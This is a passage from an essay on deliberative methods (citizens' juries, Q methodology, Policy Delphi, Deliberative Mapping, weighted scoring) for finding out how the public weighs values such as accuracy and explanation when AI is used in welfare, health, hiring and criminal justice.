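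### What carries over to questions of value

The success rates in these experiments do not transfer to value questions, because the experiments have answers that someone can score. Stasser and Titus define the best candidate as the one whom most of the group's combined information supports. They warn that this does not make him the correct choice, but they still had ratings to judge by. No rating can settle whether a hearing before a person is worth an extra month's wait for benefits. A juror who listens to everything and still puts speed first has not made an error, and a jury that changes its mind has not necessarily improved.

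The same habits probably carry over to disputes about values, which involve many facts that only a few people know. On a jury about AI in the welfare office, one member may know from experience what it is like to appeal against a refused claim, while everyone has heard that computers make mistakes. Reasons can also be known to only one person, such as an objection nobody else has thought of. If the conversation drifts towards common knowledge, the jury will spend its time on computer errors. And a juror who learns at the outset that twenty of her colleagues favour the system has less reason to listen closely to the other seven.

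These results also call for caution because the participants were students with nothing at stake, they talked for less than an hour, and the 2006 experiment required a unanimous decision. The researchers designed the tasks so that first impressions would mislead, whereas first impressions in an ordinary jury may be sound.

### Does writing a view down entrench it?

People who have written down a view may defend it. The best evidence for this risk comes from *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010). In one experiment, students worked alone on three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship. Some read one misleading list, recorded a preference, and then received the other two lists. Of these students, 4 of 16 (25%) finally chose the best candidate. Others read all three lists at once and made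 no preliminary choice, and 14 of 18 (78%) chose the best candidate.

Both sets of students finished with the same information, and neither had a group to conform to. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people find more faults in facts that contradict their view than in facts that support it, because they examine the contradicting facts more closely. The researchers estimate that almost half of all groups would fail at such tasks for this reason alone, even if members told each other everything they knew.

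This is a good argument against asking for a preference too early, but a weaker one against having people write it down. The students who did badly had written down a choice, but they had also received the evidence in two parts, and someone who reads a one-sided list will probably form a preference whether or not anyone asks her to record it. The obvious remedy is to ask participants for their preferences only after they have heard the evidence.

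Studies of real deliberation give mixed evidence on whether recording a view first entrenches it. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) had 15 lay people value 41 health scenarios individually, then discuss them and revise their answers if they wished. They changed 16 valuations, or 3.6%. Entrenchment would produce that result, but so would participants already being sure of their views. The Bloomfield jurors also ranked their options beforehand, yet their first choices changed a lot. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the first questionnaire, so views in either study might have changed more without it.

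A large deliberative poll could properly test whether writing down a preference entrenches it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a poll of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should deal with users. In a poll of that size, organisers could ask a random half for their preferences at the start and the other half only for the considerations they think matter. If writing does entrench preferences, the first half's final opinions should be closer than the second half's to the preferences the first half started with.

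Until someone runs that test, organisers should ask for concerns early and for preferences after participants have heard the evidence. They should keep both private, describe the preference as provisional, ask what would change it, and let people answer again in private at the end.

### Silent writing and a round of reasons

In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed in the United States around 1970, participants work silently before they talk. The name refers to this opening stage, when people sit together without speaking and are a group in name only.

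Suppose the 28 members of the welfare jury sit at four tables of seven. The facilitator at each table reads out one question, such as "What should the office take into account before it lets AI decide claims?" Everyone writes short answers in silence for five or ten minutes. They then take turns reading out one answer that is not yet on the list, until nobody has a new one. The facilitator writes up each answer in that person's words, and nobody comments. Next, members discuss the items one at a time, explaining what each means and giving reasons for or against it. Finally, each person privately ranks the few items that matter most to her, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

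The round directly addresses the problem Stasser and Titus found. Because each person has to add something new, a point that only one member has thought of reaches the list along with the points that all seven share. This doesn't ensure that the others will judge it fairly. The question is about considerations, which also helps by keeping verdicts out of the opening. Reading aloud reveals who wrote what, so for a sensitive topic the facilitator can collect and shuffle the cards.

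The last step is better suited to a committee that needs a shortlist than to a jury trying to understand a disagreement. An item that half the participants rank first and the other half leave out can get the same total as one that everybody ranks in the middle. The individual rankings show the difference, so the organisers should keep them.

### Policy Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, usually in the hope that they will converge. In 1970 the American researcher Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, a version meant instead to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy and the best reasons for each, leaving the decision to somebody else.

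The organising team drafts the issues and options, and participants add any that are missing. Each participant then rates the options separately for desirability and feasibility, and the arguments for importance and how much confidence they deserve. The team sends back the spread of ratings, along with anonymous reasons from people at each end. Participants reply to the reasons they reject, say which ones they accept, and rate everything again. Three or four rounds should produce a list of options, with the case for and against each and the number of participants who still support it.

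The separate ratings show what kind of disagreement people are having. Two participants might both oppose a rule that a human must review every refused claim. One might rate the rule desirable but unworkable, in which case evidence about staffing could change his mind. That evidence wouldn't address the other's objection if he rates the rule workable but undesirable because reviews would slow down everyone's payments.

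Anonymity makes it easier to hold an unpopular view and to change one's mind without embarrassment. But the rounds take weeks, people drop out, and the method favours those who write well. The team also has a lot of power over the summaries, and a participant whose argument is badly paraphrased cannot interrupt to correct it. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's results suggest sending round the reasons first and the ratings later.

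### Sorting statements to find shared viewpoints

In Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, researchers gather statements about an issue from interviews, newspapers and campaigns and reduce them to a few dozen. Each participant places every statement on a grid that runs from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The grid has few places at the ends and more in the middle, so nobody can agree strongly with everything. The researchers then calculate how similar each pair of grids is. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few patterns behind many correlations, finds groups of people who sorted the statements in similar ways. The Bloomfield groups of Pragmatists, Preservationists and Optimists came from a sort like this.

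A tiny invented example shows the arithmetic. Four jurors place five statements from −2 to +2 and use each place once.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants need their money quickly | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The office should treat identical cases identically | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Claimants should be able to talk to a human being | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Claimants should get reasons that they can challenge | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
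| The office should cut its running costs | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Comparing two jurors means squaring the difference between their placings of each statement and adding up the squares. With this grid, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of that total. Ann and Ben differ by one place on four statements, so their total is 4 and their correlation is 0.8. Cal and Dee's is also 0.8. Every other pair has a correlation of 0 or 0.2.

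Factor analysis reduces this pattern to two factors that account for 90% of the variation. The researchers then rotate the factors, a routine step that lines each one up with a cluster of people. After rotation, Ann and Ben each correlate at 0.95 with one factor and 0.05 with the other, and Cal and Dee show the reverse.

Researchers then average the grids of the people closest to each factor and write up the result as a viewpoint, usually using interviews to help. Ann and Ben want a quick and uniform service, while Cal and Dee want claimants to get a hearing and an explanation. All four put cost-cutting last, an agreement that a vote for or against AI would not have shown.

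Researchers use their own judgement to choose the statements, decide how many factors to keep and name those factors. They usually recruit participants for variety, so a Q study can show which viewpoints exist but not how many people hold them.

### Three views of end-of-life medicine

In *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) used Q methodology to study views on whether a health service should pay for expensive drugs that give terminally ill people a little more time. The question has divided the public for years, and ordinary surveys had not settled it. In a review of 23 studies, eight found that the public would pay more to extend life for people near death than for other health gains, eleven found that it would not, and four had mixed results.

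Baker's team had earlier found three viewpoints. The first is, broadly, that spending should produce the most health for the money, with no special treatment for the dying. The second is that life is precious and patients should be able to choose treatment. The third is that the quality of life and of death matters most, along with what else the money could pay for. When the team surveyed the public, respondents split roughly evenly between two viewpoints, with about 10% supporting a third.

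The most common viewpoint did not account for the limited budget, so a simple count would have favoured a position that skips the hardest part of the problem. Baker and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine whether a view is coherent and complete as well as how many people hold it. That is reasonable as long as someone asks the people who hold the view about the omission, since they may have an answer, such as that the budget should be larger.

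Baker and colleagues therefore propose recording views at three levels, which they call principles, policies and patients. A participant sorts statements of principle, then chooses between policies, then decides which of two groups of patients gets treatment when there is money for only one. People with different principles may still choose the same policy, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Others give inconsistent answers at different levels. On the welfare jury, Ben might rank identical treatment first and then make an exception for a claimant with a sick child. A facilitator can point out the conflict and let him revise either the principle or the exception.

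If participants repeat the sort after the discussion, organisers can see whose views changed and which values did not. They can also use the first sort to choose people who think differently. Baker and colleagues propose the three-level scheme for hard cases. They accept that real data may be messy and that collecting so much from each person is slow and expensive.

### STELA and later work on AI

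*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to draw up rules for chatbots from group discussion. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before meeting, each person spent about half an hour on six to nine short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. They rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale and could explain why. The groups then discussed each exchange for part of a 90-minute session, and everyone rated it again without seeing the others' ratings.

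In one exchange, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that he no longer counts as underprivileged because he has worked in industry for five years. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and referred the engineer to someone who could. Two researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

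Bergman and colleagues compared the STELA rules with those that developers had published for three chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. About 21% of the STELA rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for the other two. Rules against harmful content made up 11% of the STELA set and between 30% and 73% of the developers' sets. The participants never raised human rights or the long-term dangers of AI, which some of the developers' rules cover. Some of these differences must come from the material. Every exchange was a borderline case of offensive or biased speech, such as a clumsy answer about scholarships, so participants had little reason to bring up the long-term dangers of AI.

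STELA's order of work was sound, but its final list of 38 rules leaves out much of what the private ratings recorded. The researchers did not ask for consensus, and a rule could enter the list because one participant made a remark and one researcher noted it. The list does not show how many people supported each rule or who objected, and the article gives no figures for how the ratings changed. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that some rules may conflict, for example when avoiding harm makes a chatbot less helpful, but do not say which should take priority.

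Later projects have adopted parts of the approach. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites STELA as a precedent and has communities and subject experts decide together how to evaluate health chatbots.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which concerns AI for judging and designing public spaces, goes furthest in preserving a record of each person's views. Participants rate street scenes alone and again after a structured discussion, and the researchers keep both sets of ratings because they often differ. Some people changed a rating, while others came to interpret the criterion differently. Any remaining disagreement goes into a register of values and limits what the resulting models and maps may be used for. For instance, if residents cannot agree on what makes a street welcoming, the register can mark that criterion as contested so nobody treats a single score for it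 as settled.

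## Why people who share values weight them differently

If Rokeach is right that people mostly share the same basic values, a facilitator who asks members of a divided jury what matters to them may get much the same list from each. That list won't explain the split, so someone has to find out why a value matters more to one juror than to another, and whether the jurors disagree about values at all.

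A deliberation can easily end without anyone learning why the participants disagreed. *Tradeoff Negotiation* (Mongoven, 2018) comments on a Swiss exercise in which members of the public placed stickers on a game board to design a basic health insurance package within a budget. They agreed on a package, but several ideas for cutting costs divided them sharply, with nearly as many people rating an idea the most acceptable as rating it the least. Because the sessions were short, Mongoven could not tell whether these people had different values, experiences or information.

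### Four sources of difference

Two members of the welfare jury can both want quick decisions and a fair hearing and still disagree about AI, for at least four reasons.

| Source | How the two jurors might differ | What might change a juror's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of a value | One would accept a month's delay for a human hearing and the other would not | Other people's reasons, but not a test result |
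| Beliefs about what AI will do | One expects the system to make fewer mistakes than clerks | A trial in that office |
| Setting | One pictures a routine renewal, the other a claimant about to lose her home | Discussing the same case |
| Who bears the harm | One thinks of the average claimant, the other of people whose records are often wrong | Error figures for each group, and an argument about what is fair |

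Jurors disagree about the values themselves only when they differ on how important each value is. Two jurors with identical priorities could still take opposite sides because they hold different beliefs, have different cases in mind or worry about different people.

The setting of a decision may affect how people weight values more than they expect when they state a general principle. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to choose between flawed automated systems in one of four settings: health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In one set of options, the choices ranged from a hiring system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour them but was often wrong. How people ranked fairness, accuracy, privacy and protection against tampering depended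 on the setting. They also tended to regard unfair results as inaccurate, so a juror who puts "accuracy" first may already be including fairness.

Attitudes also differ with exposure to harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents. AI that assesses welfare claims concerned 59% of the public and 71% of Black respondents. People on low incomes saw less net benefit in AI even after the researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills.

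These figures do not separate beliefs from priorities. A Black respondent may expect facial recognition to make more mistakes about people like her, or she may think a false accusation is worse than other respondents do. She may well think both, so an organiser would have to ask her.

### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

The two British juries that put accuracy first only in health care are the clearest example of people changing their priorities from one setting to another. They met in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019, with 18 members each, and spent five days on whether an explanation is worth some loss of accuracy. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants, matching them to the population on characteristics such as age and education,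 and to a national survey on how comfortable people were with full automation.

According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped design and run the juries, members first learned about AI and the law, then heard two experts argue opposite sides. On the third and fourth days they considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them a rehabilitation programme. For each decision they chose among three systems.

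- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B matched a human expert. People could find out which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than a human expert and gave no explanation.

The jurors voted anonymously after discussing each scenario.

| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
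| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal charge | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The same 36 people voted each time, so different membership cannot explain the change. Many of them prioritized accuracy in the hospital case but gave it up in the police station case.

The jurors' reasons depended largely on what an explanation is for. In the stroke case, they thought that a correct diagnosis saved lives and that patients rarely ask how doctors reached it. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use an explanation to do better next time. Accuracy also mattered less to jurors in recruitment because they did not think every job had one best candidate. In the criminal case, they wanted the accused to be able to discuss the decision and challenge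 it if it was biased.

Some jurors who seemed to prefer explanation may instead have doubted the systems' accuracy. The organisers had told jurors how accurate each system was, but one juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in the criminal case because the data were "so subjective anyway". Another did not believe AI could detect a person's potential to reoffend. These jurors might have chosen System C if they had believed the accuracy figures.

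Jurors also used the same value to support different systems. One favoured System C because it would remove the bias of individual police officers, while another thought a custody sergeant's experience of offenders was an advantage. Both wanted fair treatment but disagreed about whether a machine or an officer was more likely to provide it. Evidence could answer at least part of that question.

The comparison between settings is flawed because jurors heard from different kinds of witnesses. For the two health decisions, they heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who use such systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. It is hard to say how this affected the votes, since a rejected applicant might have complained about getting no explanation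 or about the mistake.

The juries also sometimes disagreed with each other. In the recruitment case, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three systems, even though both juries had the same materials and facilitators. An organiser who had run only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear preference that the Manchester jury did not share.

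Jurors could not choose a system that was both the most accurate and fully explained. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, and these levels may not have matched those of real systems. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, a simple model sometimes performs about as well as a complex one, so there is no need to trade accuracy for explanation. A jury considering a particular tool should first ask whether that tool requires the trade-off.

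### Why surveys of patients give the opposite answer

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues gave a similar choice to patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of the 12,563 who answered, 70% preferred an AI system whose reasoning they could follow, and 30% preferred a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. The share choosing higher accuracy ranged from 19% in South America to 37% in Asia. These results seem to directly contradict those of the juries, where 86% chose the unexplained system for strokes and 92% for kidneys.

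However, the two groups answered different questions. The patients chose between "a high degree of accuracy" with a clear explanation and "a higher accuracy" without one. They weren't told how big the difference was, and the option with an explanation was already highly accurate. For the jurors, choosing a full explanation meant accepting a system that performed worse than a human expert. Someone could reasonably give up a little accuracy for an explanation in the survey but refuse to give up a lot on the jury.

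*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the starting level matters. In the study, 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. The study did not test explanations. When the AI's performance rose from worse than a general practitioner's to about the same, people became 19 percentage points more likely to choose the visit. A further rise to better than a specialist's added only another 13 points. People seem to care more about avoiding a bad diagnostic tool than about improving an adequate one.

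The patients in Busch's survey also had no time to hear evidence or discuss the choice, and the researchers surveyed whoever was available and willing in 2023. Deliberation may have moved the jurors towards accuracy, but we can't tell by comparing two groups that answered different questions.

People prefer explanation even more strongly when the question is general. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 62% wanted an explanation to accompany every decision and only 8% thought accuracy more important. Respondents were told that an explanation might not always be possible, but the question did not specify a setting or an amount of accuracy, so one person could answer with a courtroom in mind and another with a stroke ward.

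Researchers can estimate people's weights more closely with a choice experiment, in which they vary several features at random and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 US job seekers eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
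|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, in which case they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. But people valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the same was true of an explanation. People may want to be able to answer back even when the system is usually right. But the experiment can't rule out that when the system makes many errors, people lose faith in the appeal as well as in the system.

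If the first interpretation is correct, a more accurate system will not satisfy everyone who asks for an appeal. A juror deliberating on welfare decisions who wants claimants to have a hearing may be asking for respect as well as fewer errors. If so, a facilitator who keeps offering her better error figures has misunderstood the disagreement. But the choices in the study were hypothetical, and the participants, who came from an online research panel, could not reject both systems.

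Choice experiments on health care also differ in how much weight participants gave accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 of these experiments and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. Yet *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study in which explanation mattered more to dermatology patients than accuracy did (26.6% of total importance versus 20.6%).

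Percentages like these are easy to misread because they depend on which versions of each feature a survey includes. Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers take the difference in appeal between the best and worst version of each feature, then divide it by the sum of these differences for all features. If every tool in a survey is fairly accurate, accuracy will get a low percentage even from people who care about it a lot. A claim that explanation matters more than accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it includes the levels of accuracy that people were comparing.

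### Scoring a scan-reading tool

*Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* describes focus groups in Germany that discussed using AI to read scans. Those who took a side were split about evenly on whether a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow, was acceptable if it had proved superior.

A hospital has to choose between two scan-reading tools, which a panel has scored from 0 to 10.

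| | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9 | 3 |
| Tool B | 6 | 8 |

In weighted scoring, each person divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Nina and Omar both value accuracy and explanation, and they agree on how each tool scores on both. Nina gives accuracy 0.7 and explanation 0.3. Tool A gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2, and Tool B gets 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, so she chooses A. Omar gives accuracy 0.4 and explanation 0.6. For him, Tool A gets 5.4 and Tool B gets 7.2, so he chooses B.

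If the accuracy weight is *w*, the explanation weight is 1 − *w*. Tool A's total is 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 6*w*. Tool B's is 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 2*w*. The totals are equal when 8*w* = 5, so *w* = 0.625. Anyone who gives accuracy more weight than that chooses A.

A vote is therefore a poor measure of how far apart people are. Jurors with accuracy weights of 0.60 and 0.65 nearly agree but vote against each other, while jurors at 0.65 and 0.95 vote together. Nina and Omar also only need to discuss whether accuracy's weight in this decision should be above or below 0.625, without settling on a single number.

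The other sources of difference can produce the same split. Suppose Nina learns that Tool A makes more mistakes on scans from older machines, which this hospital uses, and lowers its accuracy score from 9 to 8. Its total falls to 6.5, just below Tool B's 6.6. She now agrees with Omar about what to buy, though her priorities have not changed. Omar might use Nina's weights for an emergency scan, when nobody has time to read an explanation.

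An average score can also hide who is harmed. If the makers trained Tool A on few scans from one ethnic group, it might deserve only a 5 for accuracy with those patients. Even with Nina's weights, its total for them would be 4.4, against 6.6 for Tool B. A jury could add accuracy for the worst-served group as a separate criterion, but organisers may have to suggest it. In the rash experiment, people preferred AI trained on representative data, but they rated AI trained mostly on white, male and wealthy patients no lower than AI they knew nothing about. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they had no information.

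The meaning of a weight also depends on the scale used for scoring. If an accuracy score of 10 means missing no cancers and 0 means missing 20 in every 100, Tool A, which misses 2, scores 9, and Tool B, which misses 8, scores 6. If A scores 3 and B scores 8 on the other criterion, a juror who weights both criteria equally prefers B, by 7.0 to 6.0. But if an accuracy score of 0 means missing only 10 in every 100, the same tools score 8 and 2 on accuracy, and equal weights favor A, by 5.5 to 5.0.

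So it is better to ask jurors about the actual gap between the tools, such as whether they would accept six more missed cancers in every 100 to get Tool B's explanations instead of Tool A's. Many people who say they prefer explanation might hesitate at that, and some would not. It is therefore a mistake to ask jurors whether accuracy matters more than explanation and turn the answers into weights.

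### Deliberative Mapping

Deliberative Mapping lets citizens and specialists do this kind of scoring together. Its developers first used it on the "kidney gap", the shortage of donor kidneys for transplant. It relies on multi-criteria mapping, a form of weighted scoring that keeps each person's scores and weights, along with their uncertainty. According to the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, the aim is to reveal how people differ, not to reach consensus, although common ground may appear.

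Four panels of citizens from north London worked on the kidney gap over three months. The organisers separated the panels by gender and social background because they thought people would speak more confidently among others like themselves. This loses some of the benefit of having people who disagree talk to each other, though the organisers could still compare the panels afterwards. A range of specialists appraised the same problem, starting with individual interviews.

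The project's Deliberative Mapping user guide from 2004 sets out six sessions for each panel and a joint workshop.

1. The panel members discuss why they came and what they already know, and the researchers introduce the problem.
2. They go through a list of options that the researchers have prepared, add their own and agree on what each option means.
3. They choose criteria for judging the options, working alone, then in pairs, then together.
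4. Each person scores every option on every criterion and puts the scores on a poster. The group discusses the range of scores and picks questions for the specialists.
5. At the workshop, specialists answer these questions in public in the morning. In the afternoon, panel members can walk up to any of them and talk.
6. Back in their own panels, people revise their scores. Each then divides 100 points among the criteria to show how much each one matters, and the researchers calculate a ranking of the options for each person and for the group.
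7. In the last session, the panel reviews the results and the process.

People assign the weights last, after they have argued about the scores and questioned the specialists. This makes it harder to mistake a factual dispute for a difference in priorities. If two people give the same scores and still disagree, the disagreement must come from their weights.

In multi-criteria mapping, people normally give each option two scores on each criterion, one on optimistic assumptions and one on pessimistic ones, and explain the gap. In the scan-reading example, Nina and Omar might agree that Tool A scores 9 for accuracy if it works as well as it did in trials, but only 5 if it copes badly with the hospital's machines. They give Tool B an optimistic score of 6 and a pessimistic score of 5. The scores for explanation stay at 3 for Tool A and 8 for Tool B.

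| | Tool A, pessimistic to optimistic | Tool B, pessimistic to optimistic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina (0.7 accuracy, 0.3 explanation) | 4.4 to 7.2 | 5.9 to 6.6 | Depends on how well Tool A works |
| Omar (0.4 accuracy, 0.6 explanation) | 3.8 to 5.4 | 6.8 to 7.2 | Tool B in every case |

The researchers draw these ranges as a map, with one bar per option for each person or group. Here the hospital could use the map to see what a local trial could achieve. The trial might settle Nina's choice, but more evidence about accuracy could not change Omar's, because he prefers Tool B even on the most favourable view of Tool A. A conversation about why he values explanation so highly might be more useful. Q methodology can find people who think like Nina or Omar, but it does not calculate what their priorities imply for each option.

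A group ranking can hide a split, as the totals in the nominal group technique can. If half a panel has Nina's weights and the other half has Omar's, the average totals on the original scores are 6.3 for Tool A and 6.9 for Tool B. An organiser who published only the averages would report that the panel preferred B, even though half of it preferred A.

In the kidney case, Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Deliberative mapping* that the method recorded both shared and divergent judgements and gave participants many chances to learn. These favourable conclusions come from people who developed the method. Anyone who questions an option's rank can trace it back through the scores and weights, though the scores themselves may be poor. The STEPS Centre adds that common ground found this way is more robust because people have tested it so thoroughly. That is plausible, but checking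 it would require going back to the participants a year later.

The main obstacle is the time and money the method takes. The kidney project took a year and a half and needed skilled facilitators, paid participants and a lot of transcription. A later project used the method for Britain's radioactive waste, a decision that could justify that much effort. A hospital choosing software could do a small version in two days, with two or three options and no more than five criteria. But it should keep the two scores for each criterion and the individual weights, which are easy to collect.

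### Values that may not fit on one scale

Weighted scoring assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. Some philosophers deny that this is always possible. They call two values incommensurable if no common scale can measure both.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two options are equally good. Suppose a patient has thought hard about Tools A and B and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to Tool A, such as one more cancer found in every 10,000 scans, should make it the better choice. But she may still be unable to choose. The improved tool is clearly better than the old Tool A but not clearly better than Tool B, so A and B could not have been equal. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, describes such options as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

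A single total for each tool cannot represent this, because two totals are either equal or different, and any improvement to one tool would break a tie. The patient may be unsure of her own priorities, in which case the test shows less than it seems to. Either way, a range of weights describes her better than one number. If she can only say that accuracy should get a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, Tool B scores higher at one end of that range and Tool A at the other, so her priorities do not decide between them.

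The hospital has to buy something, and whatever it buys implies a weight. Choosing Tool A, for example, implies a weight of at least 0.625 for accuracy. But this number describes only that purchase. The managers may never have thought in those terms, and their next decision may imply a different weight. People often choose between things they cannot measure against each other, so a choice does not prove that they had a scale in mind.

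The objection is harder to answer when a juror treats explanation as a right. She may hold that nobody should face a criminal charge without learning why, however accurate the system is. Giving explanation a weight of 0.6 or even 0.9 misrepresents her view, because a high enough accuracy score could still outweigh it. In the dermatology study, 41.6% of patients seemed to treat traceability as a condition rather than a preference, saying they would not rely on AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions.

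People drop some conditions when they see what they would have to give up to keep them. Most of the British jurors accepted a system that gave no explanation when the alternative was a worse chance of surviving a stroke. In the criminal case, 17 of the 36 thought an explanation very important, and no level of accuracy seems to have changed most jurors' minds. But the jurors had to pick one of three systems, so their votes show which one they would choose if forced to, not whether they found it acceptable.

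A facilitator can test a condition by asking what would make the juror give it up. If she would accept an unexplained tool that halved the number of deaths, her condition is a very strong preference, and a scoring exercise can include it. If no improvement would persuade her, the panel should apply her condition before it calculates any scores. A minimum explanation score of 5, for example, would rule out Tool A however much weight anyone gives to accuracy. Other members may reject that minimum, and changing the weights won't resolve their disagreement because it is about whether to set a limit at all.

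## Running the discussion so that disagreement is examined

A juror who says that nobody should face a decision without an explanation may, when asked, turn out to be willing to give up the explanation for a large enough benefit. She is more likely to admit this to people she trusts, and someone has to ask her while the others are still listening. A facilitator can build that trust and time the question well, largely by putting the parts of the discussion in a sensible order.

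### A sequence for the facilitator

Once the welfare jury has heard its evidence, a facilitator could take seven of its members through five steps in a day.

| Step | Questions that do the job |
|---|---|
| Agree on norms | What would make it easier to say something that most of this table disagrees with? What should we do when one person has talked for a long time? |
| Widen the range of views | Who would object to everything we have said so far, and why? Which of the written answers have we not discussed? |
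| Ask for the reason and value behind each view | What experience are you drawing on? What would we lose if the office did the opposite? |
| Restate opposing views fairly | Can you put her view in a way that she would accept? What did he leave out? |
| Narrow the options | Which options can we drop? What change would let you live with this one? What exactly do we still disagree about? |

The private answers that members wrote earlier help with the second step. The facilitator can read out a view that nobody at the table supports, or that a supporter has kept quiet about, without saying who wrote it.

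At the third step, she tries to find out what kind of disagreement the group has. One man may oppose the system because his sister's claim went wrong. If he would still oppose a system that made half as many mistakes as the clerks, the group can stop arguing about error rates and ask him what else worries him.

Restating a colleague's view accurately takes patience. A juror might sum up her view as "you don't trust computers". She replies that a computer can do the sums, but that a person should break the news to someone who is about to lose her rent money. He keeps trying until she says he has it right. He doesn't have to agree with her, but he now has a better argument to answer.

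The jurors themselves should do the restating. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the strict rules that moderators follow in deliberative polls. Moderators do not give opinions, take shows of hands, rephrase what people say or push for consensus. They do not even correct false statements. A moderator who did so would become a participant with unusual authority, and she might be wrong. She can instead ask the table what it would need to know and send that question to the experts. This works only if the experts are still available, so organisers should schedule a session with them after the small groups have met.

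The group narrows the options last because people tend to stop looking for reasons once they agree. It need not settle on one option. For example, it might drop full automation and a complete ban but keep two versions of human review, with a clear account of why some members prefer each.

The sequence as a whole is a practical suggestion. Researchers have better evidence about its first step.

### What comparisons of forums show

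*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 forums, including the Bloomfield jury. Participants privately rated statements of values and beliefs, and ranked policy options, before and after deliberating. The researchers used these answers to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which is higher when people's differences over what to do match their differences in values and beliefs. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average gain was about 0.11 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The Bloomfield jury's rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was unusually large.

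Group building, the activities at the start that prepare people to work together, was associated with the largest gains. The researchers scored it from 1 to 5. At level 3, the most common practice, organisers tell participants the rules. At level 4, participants write their own, usually choosing respect, reciprocity and trust, much as an organiser would have done. This probably helps because people feel bound by rules they made. Level 5 adds training in how to think. Only one forum, in Uppsala, Sweden, reached it, using mindfulness exercises. Each step up the scale was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher, though the improvement may not have been steady.

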